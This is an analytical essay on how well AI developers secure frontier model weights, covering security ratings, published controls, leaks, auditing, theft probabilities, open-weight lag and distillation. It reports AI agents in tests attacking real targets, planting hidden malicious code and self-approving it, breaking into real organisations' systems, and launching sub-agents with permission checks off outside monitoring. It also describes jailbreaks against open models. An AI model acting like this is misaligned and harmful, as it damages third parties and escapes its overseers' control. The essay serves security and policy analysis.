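Some models can already attempt complicated attacks with little direction. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project by hiding it in a genuine fix, then used a second account to approve the change. The agent had picked the wrong project, but its method was a basic form of supply-chain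 attack, one of the routes by which RAND expects thieves to reach model weights.

Deployment safeguards also help protect the weights. Classifiers that detect hacking make it harder for a thief to use one company's model to break into that company or its competitors. A thief who already has an unguarded copy of a strong model does not face this obstacle and can use the copy to help steal the next model.

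## How secure are frontier weights in practice, and who checks?

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If that is right, the two companies can probably keep most criminals away from their weights but not a capable state. Anthropic disputes the reviews, though it has said that it can't stop the most capable attackers.

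### The December 2026 reviews

The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its questions.

Brianna Rosen, a critic who used to work on the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, gave much the same assessment on the record. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what it takes to resist a country such as China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access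 to sensitive information, all of which could slow their work. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with them.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about risk. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She is not entirely independent of the scale behind the rating, since RAND thanks her for contributing to its 2024 report.

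According to Faisal, Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, because many of the controls that separate SL3 from SL2 are invisible from outside, such as how many people can copy the weights and whether authorised staff can read them directly. An outsider would have to rely on published documents and on what current or former employees say. But the objection doesn't show that the rating is too low, since an assessor without access could also miss weaknesses. The company could settle the matter only by letting an outsider inspect its systems and then publishing the result.

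SL3 would still be an improvement on a few years ago. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team recalls that in 2022 the team had two people, both part-time. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, and had found very poor protection against espionage at some of the leading companies. By contrast, *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. That agrees with the December rating, but it may not be independent evidence, because writers on this subject tend to draw on the same few sources.

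The companies may now also hold undisclosed discoveries worth stealing. Two days before the newspaper's report, the NSA warned that such discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. The NSA also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. In principle, that data could include weights sent between data centres, although the model might be out of date by the time anyone decrypted them.

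### Anthropic's own account

Four months earlier, Anthropic had described its security in an appendix to its August 2026 Risk Report. According to the blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminal groups, activist hackers and corporate espionage. It does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop these attackers.

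Anthropic's statement about itself is credible because it is awkward for a company to admit. Its statement about everyone else is weaker evidence, since Anthropic presumably can't inspect its competitors' defences, but the December reviews suggest that OpenAI is no better.

The reviews and the appendix also conflict less than Anthropic's complaint suggests. RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop insiders, while Anthropic has, since May 2025, excluded the best-placed insiders from the threats ASL-3 must stop. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall just short of SL3.

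The appendix lists ten controls:

| Control | What it does against a thief |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on outbound data | Slow down the copying of a very large file |
| A second person's approval for access to weights | Stops one employee, or one stolen account, from acting alone |
| A list of approved programs | Blocks software that an intruder brings in |
| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless by itself |
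| Device authorisation | Keeps out computers that the company has not approved |
| Limits on cloud storage locations | Make it harder to move files to storage that the thief controls |
| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | Shorten the useful life of a hijacked session |
| Network segmentation | Stops an intruder in one part of the network from moving freely to others |
| Central monitoring | Looks for unusual behaviour across the company |
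| Rules on network sources | Reject powerful commands from unapproved locations |

Several items match RAND's recommendations. But Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls, and the published text does not show which six. A caveat might be trivial, such as a short delay in applying a rule to new machines, or serious, such as a data centre where the control does not yet work.

The redactions make it hard to rely on any particular control. Suppose a reader thinks the case against theft rests mainly on outbound limits and second-person approval. If each control is equally likely to be among the six, the chance that neither of these two has a hidden caveat is

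C(8,6) / C(10,6) = 28 / 210 ≈ 13%

Anthropic has an obvious reason for the redactions, since a list of exceptions would help a thief choose where to start. But the redacted text is what a reader would most need to estimate q, the chance of theft.

### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models of their own. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised to stop corporate espionage teams and made no exception for these three companies. If a senior executive at one of them approved an operation, a team could have physical access to machines that process Claude's weights for as long as it needed. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a competent team could then extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

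Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that the company made no exceptions for cloud environments when applying its ASL-3 protections. He would not discuss particular partners. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic had quietly held its cloud deployments to a lower standard, but it doesn't explain how the protections would stop a company that owns the building and the servers.

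Another reply is that the policy excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, and a technician who maintains the servers arguably has access to systems that process the weights. On this reading, Anthropic never promised to stop the provider's staff, so it kept to its policy.

The answer depends on what counts as authorised access. A cloud provider may authorise a technician to repair a server without authorising them to read what it is processing. Anthropic may authorise one of its own engineers to run the model while software logs every step. Very few people should have permission to copy the weights to a new machine or to work on them without extensive logging. If any of these permissions makes someone an insider, the exclusion covers a great many people. If insiders are only those who can copy the weights or work on them without extensive logging, nearly everyone at a cloud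 provider is an outsider whom Anthropic had promised to stop.

The narrower meaning seems closer to what an ordinary reader of the policy would expect. Calling a competitor's employee an insider at Anthropic is odd, and critics estimated that the broad meaning left out hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive to get the weights. Even if each of them is very honest, the risk adds up. If 300 people each had a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a year, the overall chance would be about 3%.

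Cloud providers have strong reasons not to steal the models they host. A provider caught copying a customer's model would risk prosecution and the loss of other customers, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. A more plausible danger is that a foreign intelligence service recruits someone who works in the data centre. Confidential computing should eventually help, but it is not yet reliable against someone who can physically tamper with the chips.

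Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has had no security requirement that could block a release, so the dispute no longer affects whether the company may release a model. It still affects how people should read the August appendix. Anthropic counts corporate espionage among the threats it can handle, and that claim is much stronger if it includes espionage by the companies that house its weights.

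### The record of leaks and breaches

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of a leading company losing control of its weights. About a week after Meta announced the model in February 2023, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. When a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases, the public found out because the person who had the files shared them publicly.

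Other known breaches involved information about AI systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees that year, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres to a personal account, most of them over about a year.

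The most detailed disclosures in 2026 came from Anthropic. None involved stolen weights, but they give some idea of how quickly a leading developer notices problems.

The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview had access to the model for roughly two weeks before Anthropic learned of the breach, which it then contained within 90 minutes. For weights, the speed of detection matters more than the speed of response, because a thief could copy a one-terabyte file in two weeks at an average of only about 0.8 megabytes a second.

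In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. A misconfigured test environment run by another company had let the models reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company found the break-ins by searching old records after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Mowshowitz says the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Anthropic later called the incidents partly "a failure of operational security".

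Another case in the August report is closer to weight security. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and the company's automated monitoring didn't cover these agents either. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which a thief who wanted only to copy files would have no reason to do. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the problem, although its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

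### What the absence of known thefts shows

No theft of frontier weights had become public by the end of 2025. How reassuring that is depends on how many thefts would become public. Let q be the chance that a given developer suffers a theft in a given year, and let d be the chance that the public then hears about it. Over n developer-years (one developer holding valuable weights for one year), the chance of hearing about no thefts at all is

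(1 − qd)ⁿ

In the earlier example of five developers over four years, n is 20. A statistician would normally rule out a value of q only if it implied less than, say, a 5% chance of no publicly known thefts. If every theft becomes public, that rules out values above about 14%. If half do, the limit is 28%, and if one in five do, it is 70%. If fewer than 14% of thefts become public, the record doesn't rule out any value of q, even 100%, which would mean that every developer's weights are stolen every year.

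A longer record without a publicly known theft would help only slowly. Ruling out a 4% annual chance of theft per developer would take about 74 developer-years without a known theft if every theft became public, and 149 if only half did. By then the security, the attackers and the models would all have changed, so the early years would be weak evidence of the current risk.

The record is informative about thieves who publish the weights or sell them widely, because they can hardly stay hidden, so d is close to 1 for that kind of theft. But d may be very low for a state that keeps its copy private, and there is little reason to assume that states haven't tried. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, have catalogued more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft of intellectual property between 1995 and 2024. The security firm CrowdStrike said in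 June that hackers linked to China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year. China has long denied such accusations.

On the same day as the SL3 report, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. US officials said the hackers had used an AI tool called Artex, which automates attacks and lets hackers move quickly between targets. The Jerusalem Post notes that Reuters could not verify this story either. If the story is true, hackers have breached agencies with far more experience of espionage than any AI company.

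### Who checks

A developer's own security team knows the most about how secure its weights are. It can read the logs, inspect the code and try to break in, and it knows what the redacted caveats contain. Companies are also hiring people who understand espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who says big technology companies are now targeted much as countries are. But the team works for the company whose security it is judging, and the company decides what to publish. Anthropic gives employees one way around this through a formal policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them.

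Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report, and thinks it should next time. The report contains a review of its misalignment chapter by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review includes at least one reasonable concern, but it is not an independent audit of the company's security.

Outside auditors and professional testers can examine a company's internal systems if the company lets them. An audit usually checks the company against a list of security controls, while a test tries to get past those controls and so shows more about whether someone could steal the weights. The company hires the auditors or testers, agrees on the scope with them, receives the full report and can usually keep it confidential, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

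Embedded assessors work inside the company for a time but answer to another organisation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this kind of work at Anthropic several times. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR and a separate internal team all the text it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In August, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the hacking incidents.

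These jobs show that a company can let an outsider examine secret systems without publishing a guide for attackers. But they all concerned what AI models might do, not whether a hacker or a bribed engineer could take the weights. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that developers should give independent evaluators access to their internal systems, so that evaluators can assess safety measures as well as models. Such access could extend to weight security, though that would require people with quite different skills from model evaluators.

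An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign state has stolen a model before the developer does, for instance by spying on the thief. It also knows more than everyone else about what state hackers can do. But it may be unable to share what it knows without exposing its sources. Regulators mainly see the documents that developers must provide by law, and reading a security plan is a much less demanding check than testing it. If the report about the CIA and FBI is right, a developer would also have reason to worry about giving a government agency a full description of its defences.

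| Who checks | What they can see | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's security team | All logs, code and known weaknesses | Whatever the company approves |
| Paid auditors and testers | Systems within a scope the company agrees | Often only that the work took place |
| METR, in its work at Anthropic | Redacted text and some internal systems | Summaries, without the details of serious weaknesses |
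| RAND, in the December reviews | No internal systems, according to Anthropic | A rating, through unnamed sources |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign operations, in some cases | Very little |
| Regulators | Documents that developers must provide | Mostly the versions that developers publish |

The people who can see the most are generally the least free to publish it.

### Why secrecy makes credit hard to justify

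Developers can publish a lot about jailbreaks because they can fix them. Anthropic can describe how many people attacked its classifiers, how long they took and how many succeeded, because this information is of little use to an attacker once the company has fixed the weakness. A weakness in a data centre may take months or years to fix, so the company keeps quiet about it. Readers can therefore check much of the evidence for s, the share of harm that safeguards stop, but must take q largely on trust.

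A developer's claim that its security is strong is weak evidence, because a developer with bad security would say much the same thing. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that a developer's security is good at 50%, and that developers would call their security strong 95% of the time when it is good and 90% of the time when it is bad. The claim should then raise the reader's estimate only to 51%.

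A real test does more. Suppose developers with good security pass an outside test 90% of the time and those with bad security pass 30% of the time. A published pass should then raise the estimate from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

These figures are invented, but the gap between 51% and 75% comes from the chance of failing, which readers can benefit from knowing without any details of the defences. The testers could publish which class of attacker they imitated, how long they had, whether they reached the weights and whether anyone noticed them, without telling a thief which weaknesses to exploit.

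A published pass is good evidence of security only if the public would also hear about a failure. If a developer can take the test up to three times and publish only a pass, a developer with bad security will pass at least once about 66% of the time. A published pass then raises the reader's estimate that security is good to only 60%, even though the test is as hard as before. An assessor who sees everything but needs the company's permission to report a failure therefore gives the public much less evidence than one who can publish either result.

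## Does theft matter if adversaries can get similar abilities another way?

Weight security can prevent only the harm that a thief could not have done without the stolen model. An adversary might instead download an open-weight model, distill a hosted one, or gain access to the hosted model without its classifiers. If any of these works nearly as well, few people would spend a year and $10 million breaking into a developer, and making the weights impossible to steal might reduce the world's risk by almost nothing.

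This objection applies just as much to safeguards. Let g be the share of the open-access harm that people could do only with this particular model. The credit becomes

credit = g · s(1 − q)

The two-route model in effect sets g at 100%. If the best open-weight model already allows 80% of the harm, g is 20%. With s at 95% and q at 4%, the credit falls from 91.2% to 18.2%, and theft lowers it by 0.8 percentage points instead of 3.8. But the classifiers also prevent much less harm, so a developer can't play down theft by pointing to open models and still claim that its classifiers prevent a great deal.

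### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap is usually measured as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open model that matches it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the average lag since January 2026 on an index of general ability compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. The gap in index scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

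Four months is probably too low an estimate of the lag. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up even if it beats the older closed model in only 5% of statistical resamples. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the longer figure may be the better guide to what a thief would gain.

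The best measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier are for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier.

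Later results are similar. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found that lag for GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the lag was about five months.

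There seems to be no published estimate of how many months open models lag behind closed ones in biology, and the indirect evidence is mixed. On a biology research benchmark run by the testing company Vals AI, the open model Kimi K3 failed 74 trials. Among closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each failed 56, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 78. The results are fairly close, though Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which may understate the closed models' abilities.

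Closed models may also be improving more slowly in biology than in hacking. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes no distinct step up in biology. The model scored about 61% on a virology test, three points more than GPT-6 Astra, while experts scored 22%. If the leading closed models' scores are levelling off, open models could get close to them without improving very fast. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that a shortage of data will widen the gap between open and proprietary AI for biology. The objection is therefore hardest to assess for biological weapons, which are the main reason for many of the safeguards.

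A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, notes that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Someone who stole Fable 5 that month would have gained nine points over GLM-5.2, even if open models caught up a few months later.

The difference tends to be larger on hard tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on writing software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle. Across all settings, Kimi K3's software hit the target in 1.6% of launches, compared with 20% for Claude Opus 5's. At linking social media accounts belonging to the same person, Kimi K3 matched the best models on the easier samples but fell behind on the hard ones.

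### How long would a stolen model stay ahead?

If open models take L months to match a closed model after its release, someone who steals it x months after release stays ahead of open models for about L − x months. With a six-month lag, theft on release day gives a lead of six months, theft four months later gives two, and theft two months before release gives eight. Thieves can also choose the newest model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so with the same lag, a thief who took the newest version at any point in between would have been three to six months ahead.

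In the two-route model, a 4% annual chance of theft adds up to about 18% over five years. But if open models catch up after six months, only a theft within the past six months gives anyone an advantage, and the chance of that is about 2%. With s at 95%, the remaining harm specific to the developer's own models is then about 7%, not 22.5%. This supports the objection, but it isn't reassuring, because old stolen copies matter less only when everyone can download something about as dangerous.

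A few months can still matter a great deal in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model had strong abilities of the same kind. UK AISI describes this lag as preparation time. Theft takes that time away, because anyone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would have had it while the defenders were still looking for the weaknesses.

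Attackers using AI don't need long to turn a security fix into a working attack. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. This result also supports the objection that theft matters less if adversaries can get similar abilities another way, since anyone can download GLM-5.3.

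Extra months help defenders less in biology. But six months may be long enough for a novice's project, and what the novice learns stays useful after the lead is gone.

### What distillation copies and what it misses

Open models keep up partly because their developers learn from closed ones. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

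According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also sent requests through a grey market of resellers called transfer stations, which hid where the requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, the companies switched automatically to another. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

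They give no figure for the time saved, and some details look careless. For example, they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but those models came out that August and September. This doesn't undermine the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

A company that distills a model can learn only from the answers it gets. It can copy skills that the hosted product shows freely, such as programming and mathematics, but not easily those that the safeguards hide. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 passed hacking requests to an older model, so Moonshot would mostly have seen the older model's answers to those requests.

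The test results fit this explanation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. The news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. This is only a hypothesis, partly because Kimi K3 came out in July, a few weeks after Fable 5, which left little time to use Fable's answers. Whatever the cause, the weakness was gone by the autumn, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5.

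Theft has no such limit. If Moonshot had stolen the weights of Fable 5, it would have had the hidden hacking skill at once, without training a model of its own. Stronger classifiers therefore increase the advantage of stealing a model over distilling it, and that advantage is largest for dangerous abilities.

A distilled copy doesn't inherit the original developer's classifiers, so its safeguards are whatever the new developer adds. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, GLM's developer, but government testers found much the same with earlier models. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking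 tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can remove any remaining refusals.

Distillation still requires a company that can train a large model, so it doesn't help a novice until somebody publishes the result. In the argument, it mainly shortens L. American developers can partly resist it. The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, and sharing information between companies. Mistakes can make copying easier, and *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that did so.

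### Access without theft

An adversary can sometimes use the full hosted model without stealing or copying anything. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging.

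Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the novices its classifiers are mainly meant to stop, and that such a novice could probably have got a job as a red-teamer. Applying for a job is far easier than breaking into a company with SL3 security. Anthropic's February risk report listed eight ways a weapon-maker might get sustained help, but it did not cover these platforms.

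Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found nothing clearly worrying, though a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The search could have missed a careful weapon-maker who asked innocent-looking questions. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real risk, but it changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" and said that other unknown gaps were now more likely.

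The contractors who used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview found a second way around the classifiers on the same platforms. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Some outside testers also have legitimate access to early models with weaker hacking safeguards, and Anthropic has asked all of them to commit to security practices.

The developer can take away all of these kinds of access, which it can't do with stolen weights. Anthropic ended access through the stolen key within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could also read what the 50,000 contractors had asked months earlier. The contractors couldn't retrain the model to remove its refusals, and anyone who had bought a key from them would have lost access when Anthropic cancelled it. With a stolen copy, the developer can't see what the model is asked, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it.

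| Route | Who can use the model | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer end it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen weights | The thief, and anyone the thief shares them with | Refusals, until somebody removes them | No |
| Open-weight model | Anyone with the hardware | Refusals, until somebody removes them | No |
| Distilled copy | Its new developer, or everyone if published | Whatever the new developer adds | It can stop further copying but not recall the copy |
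| Unguarded access | People with the right account or key | Usually refusal training | Yes, once it notices |

However, the difference depends on the developer noticing misuse. In September, WDBO carried Anthropic's statement that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified, which doesn't cover activity it missed. The classifier gap lasted eleven months, longer than open models have recently taken to catch up in hacking. Someone who had used that access throughout might have gained almost as much as from a stolen copy.

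Unguarded access is a good reason to lower s, but theft still matters almost as much. Suppose such gaps cut s from 95% to 80%. With q at 4%, theft then adds 3.2 percentage points to the remaining harm, compared with 3.8 before. The gaps themselves add 15 points, so they are a bigger problem than theft.

### Added risk or total risk?

The objection relies on judging theft by added risk, the increase in harm over what adversaries could do anyway. Total risk is all the harm they could do with AI, whichever model they use. Wallace and colleagues were partly measuring added risk when they compared their altered gpt-oss with models that others had already published. This made sense because OpenAI was about to publish the weights and nobody could withdraw the existing models.

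But judging developers only by the risk they add can excuse all of them at once. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and each faces an independent 50% chance of theft. The chance that thieves get at least one model is about 97%. If one developer made its weights impossible to steal, the chance would fall only to about 94%, so each of the five can truthfully say that its own security hardly matters. If each faced a 10% chance, the same improvement by one developer would cut the total from 41% to 34%. Each developer's excuse therefore gets stronger as everyone's security gets worse. Anthropic's collective-action argument has this weakness if a company uses it to justify doing less.

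The same thing can happen over time. If companies may publish any model that is no more than 5% more dangerous than the best one already public, ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the danger by 63%. Hosted products can also raise the baseline they are judged against. The agencies list Z.AI among the companies that distilled American models, and Z.AI then published GLM-5.3. The developers of those American models can't fairly treat everything Z.AI publishes as independent of their own products.

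No single developer controls total risk. In October 2026, people disclosed so many serious software weaknesses that some called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described this as the moment when AI's hacking risks were starting to materialise, though he also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working. Better security at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have removed the open models that were already available. Those models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's models. But Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals.

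Added risk is the right standard for a single decision when the alternatives are fixed. For example, a company dividing its security budget should spend less on an old model once people can download one that is just as dangerous. But it has to compare the old model only with weights that are already public, and do so separately for each dangerous ability. UK AISI warns that its hacking results do not apply to other abilities, so a public model that is equally good at hacking would not justify relaxing the protection of a model that could help make a pathogen. The EU Code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one uses the added-risk standard, and it at least counts only weights that anyone can already get.

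Total risk is the right standard for rules that apply to every developer, and for any claim that the danger from a kind of weapon is low. It is also right when people could still change the supposed alternative, such as a rival's poor security or a developer's own unguarded contractor accounts. A government that uses this standard has to look at open models as well as closed ones. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

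The choice of standard matters much less for the newest models, because stealing one adds a lot of risk even by the standard that is more lenient toward developers. Nobody can download an equivalent yet, defenders have had little time to prepare, and the classifiers block access to abilities that distillation would mostly miss. Theft adds especially large risk for an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't query.
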